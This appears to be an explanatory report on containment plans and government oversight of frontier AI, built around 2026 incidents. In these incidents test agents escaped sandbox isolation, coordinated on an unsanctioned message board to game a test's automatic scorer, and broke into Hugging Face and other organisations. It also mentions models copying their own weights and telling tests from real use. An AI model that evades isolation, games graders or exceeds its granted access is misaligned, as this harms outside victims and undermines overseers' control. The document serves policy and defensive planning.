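# Containment Plans and Oversight Bodies for High-Risk AI

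## What containment plans and oversight bodies are for

A containment plan is a protocol, written in advance, for stopping an AI system that has begun to misbehave. It specifies what triggers the plan, which permissions the system loses, who decides, and when the system goes offline. An oversight body is a government agency, a commission, or an industry body under government supervision that has a public mandate to check the companies building the most capable systems. The two belong together because a company writes its own containment plan, and someone outside the company must be able to check whether it would work. Both subjects were fairly theoretical until the summer of 2026, when AI systems being tested at several companies broke into other organisations' computers.

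These systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several laws define them by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights. Anyone else who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model too. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

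### Loss of control

Loss of control is the worst case that a containment plan has to cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems run outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, because somebody can still switch it off. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do harm.

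Experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first, while others consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that models showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at a level that would enable loss of control, partly because agents kept losing track of long tasks. That reason was outdated five months later, when a large group of agents kept up a joint effort for days. Even so, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It still argued for continued monitoring of the component capabilities.

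Other definitions are looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", but covers people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining it.

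The choice of wording matters in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), lists loss-of-control scenarios among the events that could lead the US government to order a shutdown. Under the strict definition, such an order would come very late, because easier measures have already failed by the time regaining control is extremely difficult. A containment plan therefore needs triggers that apply well before loss of control, whichever definition it uses.

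### Two senses of containment

People who work on AI safety use "containment" to mean two things. One is isolating a system beforehand in an environment from which it cannot reach anything that matters, which engineers call a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit the code a model can execute and keep the effects of its actions from spreading outside.

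The other purpose is to stop an incident that has already begun. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes this as cutting off what a system needs to operate, starting with data centres and networks and extending in the most extreme cases to power supply, factories and robots. He considers a system contained if it can no longer operate freely, even if it still exists. The threat must then be eliminated before emergency measures are relaxed, because lifting them early would restore the situation that made them necessary.

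A containment plan is for stopping an incident, but its chances of success depend on how well the developer isolated the system beforehand. If an agent has only ever had access to a known set of machines, ending the incident means stopping some processes and checking the logs. If it has picked up passwords to other systems, responders must first work out where it has been. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Good isolation also helps responders know when to act, because an attempt to cross a monitored boundary is about the clearest trigger a plan could name. In 2025 the RAND team found no clear thresholds in the companies' published frameworks for starting an emergency response to a loss-of-control incident.

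Once a trigger has fired, a containment plan can stop the system automatically or in steps. A circuit-breaker acts automatically when a preset condition is met, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. A graduated response moves from closer monitoring up to full shutdown, with people deciding on each step. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. He recommends deliberate escalation against a system that works to undermine control, since such a system would adapt to each measure. He concedes that real cases may well be a mixture of the two.

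### Why software is harder to contain than a reactor or an aircraft

A frontier model is harder to keep track of than a nuclear reactor, which has a known address, or an aircraft, which is listed in a register, because a model is a set of files that are easy to copy. Developers routinely copy the weights to many machines to serve many customers at once, and a thief needs only one copy. A model might also copy itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, moved weights that it had been told were its own to new servers. They add that models at the time could not reliably complete the other steps needed to survive on their own, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

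AI models are hardest to contain when developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as some do. The developer can later delete its own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can modify the model, including its safeguards.

Misbehavior is harder to contain because one set of weights can run as hundreds of agents at the same time, and a developer that catches one misbehaving learns little about how many others are doing the same. Testing is also less dependable for AI models than for aircraft, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues cite this as one reason dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

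In some ways, however, an AI incident is easier to stop than a nuclear one. Stored weights do nothing until they are run, and running a frontier model takes specialised chips, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which are physical and have owners. Once stopped, a model stays stopped, whereas a reactor continues to produce heat after shutdown and needs cooling. A developer can therefore end an incident faster than any nuclear operator could if it holds the only copy of the model, runs it on machines it controls, and notices the problem in time, but those conditions are difficult to meet.

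### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To learn what they could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages, and from 11 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

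According to Greenblatt, the agents' most common purpose, judging by their own reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The test was very hard. OpenAI reports that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents' efforts did not raise their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

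The dates matter most for a containment plan. Agents first left messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what those observations meant. Their staff closed the gaps they had found, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity in the company's own network on 19 July, and its investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI then stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and delayed some of its training.

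Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Tests of Meta and Google models led to breaches of outside organisations as well. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

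OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators used much the same words on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The incident is good evidence that isolation can fail against current models, that agents can pool their work without being told to, and that the victim may go public before the developer knows it has a problem. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control. OpenAI says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. OpenAI could stop the runs, which were its own, so the incident falls well short of the strict definition of loss of control. It also doesn't show how well a developer could stop a system that was trying to prevent this. The limited harm is only partly reassuring, because the agents had gained far-reaching access to Hugging Face's servers and were looking for help with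 a test.

### Evaluator, auditor, regulator, accident investigator

Outsiders can check a developer in four roles that are easy to confuse. An evaluator tests the model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety rules and the law, and whether its records support its public claims. Neither check replaces the other, because a model can do well in evaluations while its developer ignores half of its own procedures. A regulator has legal authority to set requirements, demand information, and restrict or punish developers. An accident investigator examines why something went wrong, with the aim of preventing a repeat.

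An evaluator with a public mandate does not necessarily have a regulator's powers. The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), assesses models, but developers have cooperated with it under voluntary agreements. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that it had no permanent head. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because the companies can limit their access or do without them.

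In the inquiry into the July break-in, an AI evaluator stood in for an accident investigator. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sent two people, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, sent a third. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and took no payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether OpenAI's remedies would help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the root causes, which could take weeks or months. An investigator with statutory powers would not have to negotiate its scope with the company.

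### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

No US federal agency has a general statutory mandate to supervise frontier developers. The federal approach relies on voluntary safeguards, including a White House accord with the companies, and the bills that would impose duties have not yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey from the law firm Baker McKenzie. In early October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given 120 days to report on the risks and the government's responsibilities, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Congress may act after new Democratic majorities take over in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills, is already being reworked.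 California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier laws. California's is in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. Virkkunen gave a more cautious account in November: the office had sent both companies further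 questions on 6 November, and she told ECO that requests for information always come first and investigations may follow.

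## Writing a developer's containment plan

Developers still mostly decide for themselves how they would handle a catastrophe, as the business magazine Inc. Russia noted in August 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety policy. Every policy METR examined for the report's first edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. A containment plan is for use when those safeguards fail.

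Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, defines a containment plan as one that takes effect when a developer detects a model trying to get around human control. The plan sets out, among other things, who may keep working with the model and on what terms. This trigger is slightly too narrow, because agents can also do damage by accident, and the same plan should cover that case.

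The plan also has to cover models that the public never sees. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, and developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed safeguards for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a remark relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

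### Triggers

The easiest trigger to write is a single event that should never happen in normal operation, such as an agent trying to connect to an address outside its sandbox, using a password nobody gave it, or changing the software that monitors it. These events appear in machine logs, so the developer can detect them without working out what the model was trying to achieve. But these triggers only catch what the developer thought of in advance.

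A developer can also stop the system when the rate of flagged actions rises well above its usual level. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), this is one of the practices Guidelight looks for. A rate can reveal a pattern that no single event would, but someone has to choose the threshold, and a slow increase may never reach it. A sensible plan therefore uses both rates and single events as triggers.

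Some triggers have to come from outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had connected its own agents to it, so a credible report from a possible victim should start the plan even if the developer's own monitors have detected nothing. Another company's disclosure should also start it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's revelations prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found breaches of its own going back as far as April. A plan could require such a search within 48 hours of any developer reporting an escape.

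None of this helps if the alarm reaches someone who does not understand it, as happened with OpenAI's early warnings. Each trigger should therefore create a record that stays open until a named person closes it and writes down why.

Triggers that rely on a model's own account of what it is doing will probably become less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes a researcher who told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Logs of network connections and password use are harder to fake, at least if the developer keeps them on machines the agents cannot reach. Even so, Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and other conventional security tools essential but possibly insufficient.

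### Automatic stops, human decisions and false alarms

Suppose that 1,200 agents, about the number that used the message board in July, each take one action every ten seconds. If the person on duty needs 30 minutes to read the alert, reach a manager and get permission, the agents will take 216,000 actions before anyone intervenes. They will take 36,000 if the decision takes five minutes, and at most 1,200 if a circuit-breaker acts within ten seconds. Real agents work at uneven speeds and most of these actions would be harmless, but nobody could review 216,000 of them before deciding. This is the argument for authorising the first steps in advance, so that software or the most junior person on duty can take them without asking.

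Advance authorisation only shortens the delay after an alarm. In July, eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the first alert from OpenAI's own monitoring. At the pace in the example, agents running without a break would take about 83 million actions in eight days. Spending money on a faster stop while neglecting detection is probably a mistake.

The case for human decisions is partly about responsibility. Open Security Architecture, a library of designs for computer security, points out in a draft on AI-assisted defence that each automated decision that removes a person from the loop also removes one from the chain of accountability. The draft therefore sorts actions by impact. Software may take low-impact, reversible steps alone, must notify somebody of medium-impact ones, and needs a person's approval for high-impact ones. The same rule works quite well for containment.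 A developer can freeze an agent and unfreeze it an hour later, so that step can be automatic. Taking a product with millions of users offline should need approval from a person who can decide quickly.

The other part of the case is that even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor reviews a million agent sessions a day, of which ten involve serious misbehaviour. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. Staff then get about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real.

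Whether to act on such an alarm depends on what the stop costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping, which the developer pays either way. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. There seem to be no public figures for the cost of a false stop, so the following numbers are only for illustration:

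- Freezing one session for an hour costs perhaps $10 in lost work. If the harm at stake is $60 million, the stop pays at almost any probability.
- Halting a training run on 100,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, costs $600,000 for three hours. The stop pays once the probability reaches 1%.
- Taking a whole commercial service offline for three hours, at $10 million an hour in lost business for the developer and its customers, costs $30 million. The probability then has to reach 50%.

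With these numbers, a single alarm justifies freezing the session but not closing the service. Several similar alarms from different agents within an hour are much stronger evidence and might justify halting the run. The formula is less helpful for the worst cases. If *H* is the loss of control over a powerful system, almost any suspicion justifies almost any stop, and no company would operate that way. Narrow stops that cause little disruption are therefore valuable, because a developer can use them often.

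A false stop also does harm that is hard to measure in dollars. Customers who lose a service without good reason will look for another supplier, and engineers who lose a day's work will ask for looser triggers. After enough false alarms, staff stop taking alarms seriously. In La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts part of this, saying that companies need a more active defence but that it is more expensive and causes more friction.

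### Who may act

Established practice in computer security is to decide first who has authority. In Open Security Architecture's incident response pattern, the basic policy covers who may authorise containment, including shutting down a system. For an AI developer, the obvious candidates are the head of security, the head of safety research and the leader of the team that runs the model. The team leader knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a stop, which delays their own project. A security or safety officer on duty around the clock has less of a conflict of interest, provided the plan protects them from punishment for a stop that turns out to be mistaken.

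The plan needs deputies in case the officer can't be reached. If the officer does not answer within, say, five minutes, authority passes to the next name on the list, and the last name should belong to someone physically on shift. The person deciding also needs access to earlier warnings, which the leaders at OpenAI did not have in a usable form on 5 July.

A developer can reasonably make a system easier to stop than to restart. Any of several people may stop it alone, but restarting it requires two signatures, one from outside the team that wants to resume. A nervous employee will sometimes halt a valuable run, and companies may object to that, but a mistaken halt of a few hours does much less harm than leaving the system running for a week while everybody waits for someone more senior.

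It is harder to decide whether the chief executive may overrule a stop. Forbidding it is not very realistic in a private company, because the chief executive can usually replace the people who would refuse. The plan can at least require the chief executive to give a written reason and notify the board immediately. Adler wants these practices built into development so that they do not depend on the whims of whoever leads an organisation. In November, staff told Axios that their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

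### Which permissions go first

The first permissions to withdraw are those that let a system harm outsiders or do something irreversible. These are connections to the internet and the rest of the company's network, and every password or digital key the agents hold. The second group is the ability to start new agents or schedule tasks for later, and the channels between agents, since the July agents pooled their work through a message board. Access to tools inside the sandbox can be withdrawn a little later, because an agent with no way out can do limited damage and may still reveal what it was doing.

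The developer can cancel passwords it issued, but if its agents have picked up another company's passwords, only that company can cancel them. The plan therefore needs a list of emergency contacts and a rule that staff warn the other company immediately, without waiting for lawyers to finish the wording.

Removing permissions only from the agent that set off the alarm limits disruption. But if a second agent shows the same behaviour, it makes sense to restrict every agent that runs on that model and has similar access, because all copies run on the same weights and a weakness in one is likely to be present in the rest.

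Staff who suspect deliberate evasion should prepare all the cuts and make them at the same time, because a system that resists can adapt to each step. This works only if the model can't reach the controls. According to La Nación, Guidelight found the companies' preventive measures so weak that a misbehaving AI could disable their systems.

### Running under limits and going offline

A containment plan can allow limited use of a model during a stop. Investigators may need to run the model to reproduce what it did, and some customers may depend on uses unrelated to the incident. The plan can define a restricted mode in which named staff run a small number of copies, without network access, and approve each action. No one should use the suspect model to help investigate itself. Customers might keep a version that answers questions but cannot operate tools. OpenAI made a similar distinction in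 September, when it announced a pause of "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. A model without tools can still do harm by persuading or deceiving the people who read its answers, so this restriction suits an incident of unauthorised access better than one of manipulation.

The hardest threshold to set is the one for taking the model fully offline. The plan can leave the decision to the person in charge, who can weigh the circumstances but will be under pressure to wait for more information. Or it can set a deadline, at which the model goes offline unless someone has shown that the staff know where the agents have been. A deadline is cruder, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the model running. A ladder for the agents in the example might look like this, with illustrative times.

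| What staff or monitors observe | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One agent tries to cross a monitored boundary | Freeze that agent | Automatic |
| A second agent does the same, or agents open a forbidden channel | Cut network access and passwords for all agents on that model | Automatic, with notice to the duty officer |
| Signs of activity in another organisation's systems | Freeze every agent with tools and warn the other organisation | Duty officer, within 10 minutes |
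| Misbehaviour continues, someone has tampered with the monitoring, or its extent is still unknown after 4 hours | Take the model fully offline | Duty officer, by default unless two senior staff object in writing |

Fully offline means that every copy stops, including those that cloud companies host for the developer and those that other teams have started for experiments. A developer without a current list of these copies cannot be sure it has carried out its plan. The weights stay in locked storage, because deleting them would destroy the best evidence and not affect any copy that had already left the developer's control.

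### Evidence and replacements

Responders want to clean up quickly, while investigators want everything left as it was. Freezing agents serves both groups better than ending their processes, because a frozen agent keeps its working memory. The plan should list what staff must copy before repairs begin: transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, network logs, the exact version of the weights, the settings of the test or product, and any messages between agents. Staff should keep the copies in storage that no agent can write to. They should also record their own decisions and the time of each, since people will often ask afterwards who knew what and when.

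The list should also include records from training, because investigators can only trace misbehaviour to particular training runs if the developer has kept earlier saved versions of the model. Storing all this is expensive, and some of it will contain other people's private data, so the plan needs to limit how long the data is kept and who may read it.

The plan also has to cover the services that will stop working. The usual replacement is the previous model, which customers know and which has a longer record, but it may share the flaw if the developer trained it in a similar way. A smaller model is probably safer but will do some tasks badly. For a few uses, such as software that helps run a hospital, the right fallback may be a manual procedure. The hospital has to prepare that procedure itself, and it can do so only if its supplier has warned it that a stop is possible.

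Replacements affect the decision to stop as well as what happens afterward. A tested fallback lowers *C* in the formula above, and so lowers the probability at which a stop makes sense. An officer who knows that customers will move to an older model within minutes can act on weaker evidence than one who would be cutting them off completely.

### Restart and drills

The break-in at Hugging Face began six days after the incident of 5 July, even though OpenAI had closed the known gaps before it resumed testing. Closing known gaps is too weak a condition for resuming testing because it does not address why the agents were looking for gaps.

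A stricter plan would require an explanation of the behaviour, a fix that works when staff replay the recorded incident, and a search for the same behaviour in other runs. Developers often cannot say why a model did something, so they may never find the explanation. They could then restart with tighter limits, on fewer machines and with a date for review. Waiting for full understanding may take months, but a developer that restarts with only a patch may repeat the July incident. Tighter limits seem the better compromise as long as the system has done little harm.

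Only drills can show a developer whether its containment plan works. Open Security Architecture recommends specific training for the people who handle incidents, tabletop exercises in which leaders talk through an imaginary emergency, and wider training so that other staff know what to report. Tabletop exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion over who decides, but they cannot show whether the technical controls work. To test those, a developer has to cut off real agents without warning the staff on duty and measure how long the last copy takes to stop. It could begin with an internal system at a quiet hour. Live drills will occasionally break something, but it is better for that to happen on a day the company has chosen. Nuclear operators have rehearsed emergencies for decades.

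### How much developers have published

In August 2026, Guidelight assessed five developers on six priority practices from its own control standard, including having a containment plan, and scored each practice from 0 to 5. The table shows the containment plan scores alongside the overall grades for all six practices, which La Nación reported.

| Developer | Containment plan (0 to 5) | Grade for all six practices |
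|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | C+ |
| Google | 2 | D+ |
| xAI | 1 | D− |
| Anthropic | 0 | C+ |
| Meta | 0 | F |

OpenAI earned its score of 3 mostly through its actions. Assodigitale reports that Guidelight credited the company for repeatedly suspending work, including internal development and training, after safety incidents, and for describing what it required before restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. The score is slightly awkward because it rests partly on OpenAI's response to the July break-in, and a company that had avoided such an incident would have had less to show.

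Anthropic's zero measures something different from its ranking in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which placed it first overall and first in five of six domains, partly for its comparatively established safety framework. A developer can have a good general framework, with careful tests before release, and still publish nothing about what it would do in the first hour after an escape. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was broader still, scoring companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A reader interested specifically in containment can use the score for that practice and ignore the overall rankings.

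Guidelight used only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have a plan. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a process for restricting permissions, suspending workloads or taking a model offline, and has used it. Google objected that the report missed much of its safety work but did not answer when asked about an internal containment plan, according to Inc. Russia, and Meta declined to say whether it had one.

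Developers have good reasons to keep some details of a containment plan private, such as the exact thresholds. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told TechCrunch that a company that makes very specific public promises and then breaks them could face lawsuits for deceptive advertising. Competitors would also read the plan, and so might future models, which could learn what their developer watches for. These reasons are weaker when applied to the fact that a plan exists, who holds authority under it and when the company last tested it. Adler, quoted by the design firm ZURB, says a developer with no plan is "winging it in response to this much faster adversary".

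### Can a record of pausing replace a written plan?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times in 2026, and these pauses are the best evidence of what developers will do under pressure. On 7 August, after its first measures in July, OpenAI paused internal work on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks. That pause applied to training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

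The September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that late that month OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

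Anthropic disclosed its own measures on 31 August in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its riskier simulated training environments.

The argument for counting this conduct as evidence is that it is harder to fake than a document. A company can publish a good plan and ignore it when a release is due. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product in a year of intense competition, and it evidently can switch systems off.

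But the record is weak where a plan matters most. The companies decided when to pause, for how long and on what terms only after the event. Outsiders cannot see when leaders considered a pause and decided against it, so they cannot tell how serious an incident must be to cause one. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the judgment entirely to OpenAI. The August pauses did not prevent the September incident. Most of these decisions also took days, so they are very little help in planning for the first 30 minutes. Shelving a release is a different kind of measure, because the model and the agents that run on it remain inside the company.

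Pauses can also be good publicity. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies have to gain from their warnings. The pauses cost real money, so this is no reason to dismiss them, but a future leader facing a different market might not repeat them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in November that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If these include written triggers and a named officer, OpenAI has moved some way from a record of pauses towards a plan.

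A record of pausing should count as evidence that a developer can carry out the later steps of a plan, and Guidelight's 3 out of 5 seems about right for that. It can't replace a written plan, because a habit of pausing gives an auditor no written trigger to test against the logs. Writing a plan isn't a great burden either, since METR (2025) has released a public-domain template for a developer's wider safety framework, with example wording.

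### Once the weights are public or stolen

Every step so far assumes that the developer controls the machines the model runs on. Once someone else has the weights, the developer cannot withdraw that copy's permissions or shut it down. It also cannot see the logs, so most of its triggers will never fire. Somani and colleagues note that open models are hard to monitor because people can use and modify them with limited oversight.

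A developer can do more after a model is stolen than after it is published. A thief has only one copy at first and has reasons to hide it, so there may be time to warn the authorities and the companies that rent out chips. The containment plan can also treat the theft as an emergency. The weights of a frontier model are very large files, so limiting how much data can leave the machines that store them would slow a thief down and set off an alarm. That alarm should trigger one of the plan's fastest automatic responses, because cutting the connection may prevent the theft only while the transfer is still under way.

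Thousands of people may download an open model's weights on the day of release. The developer can then warn users or release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last containment decision. Before publishing, the developer has to test modified copies with the safeguards removed for the behaviour that would have triggered a stop, because some users will make such copies.

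## Giving a government the power to restrict or shut down a model

A containment plan works only if the developer is willing to use it. The company may not agree that there is an emergency, or it may decide that a week without revenue is worse than the risk. To stop the model anyway, a government needs the authority to issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut it down. The United States has no law that creates this power specifically for AI, so when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

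A statute that creates this power has to specify what triggers it and how certain the government must be that the trigger has occurred. It also has to specify which official decides, what measures that official can order, and how long an order lasts. The company needs a way to appeal, and the government needs a way to check that the model has stopped. The penalty for defying an order has to cost the company more than obeying it would.

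These choices depend on one another. Acting on weak evidence is tolerable if the order expires within weeks and a court can review it quickly, but much harder to defend if the order can last for years. An official who can order only a full shutdown will need stronger evidence than one who can start by slowing the model down.

### Two bills of 23 July 2026

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on the same day that would give the government power to restrict or shut down a model: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the first. The second comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft of 4 June. They split up the draft because a single bill would have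 had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act contains the draft's safety rules for the largest models, with the emergency orders in section 8.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to do that because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee.

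Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws remain in force, but she had still not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The comparison below therefore uses the July texts.

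| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Standard of proof | The secretary "determines" it; no standard stated | A preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
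| Measures | Any proportionate action, from suspending accounts to full shutdown | Suspending or restricting all or part of development, deployment or internal use |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days provisional, then 90 days final, renewable |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing on request, decided within 30 days; courts only after a final order |
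| Verification | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review | None stated |
| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The bills set different triggers for these powers. Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident can be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It can also be an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism. Finally, it can be a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Models do small unintended things every day, so a determined secretary could probably find a covered incident at almost any large developer.

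The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending. In the most serious cases, the government can therefore act before harm occurs, which is earlier than the Kill Switch Act allows.

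The FRONTIER Act also requires the government to justify its orders more fully. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, and a technical assessment if the secretary has published methods for making one. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but US government contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. That standard seems right for an order lasting 45 days.

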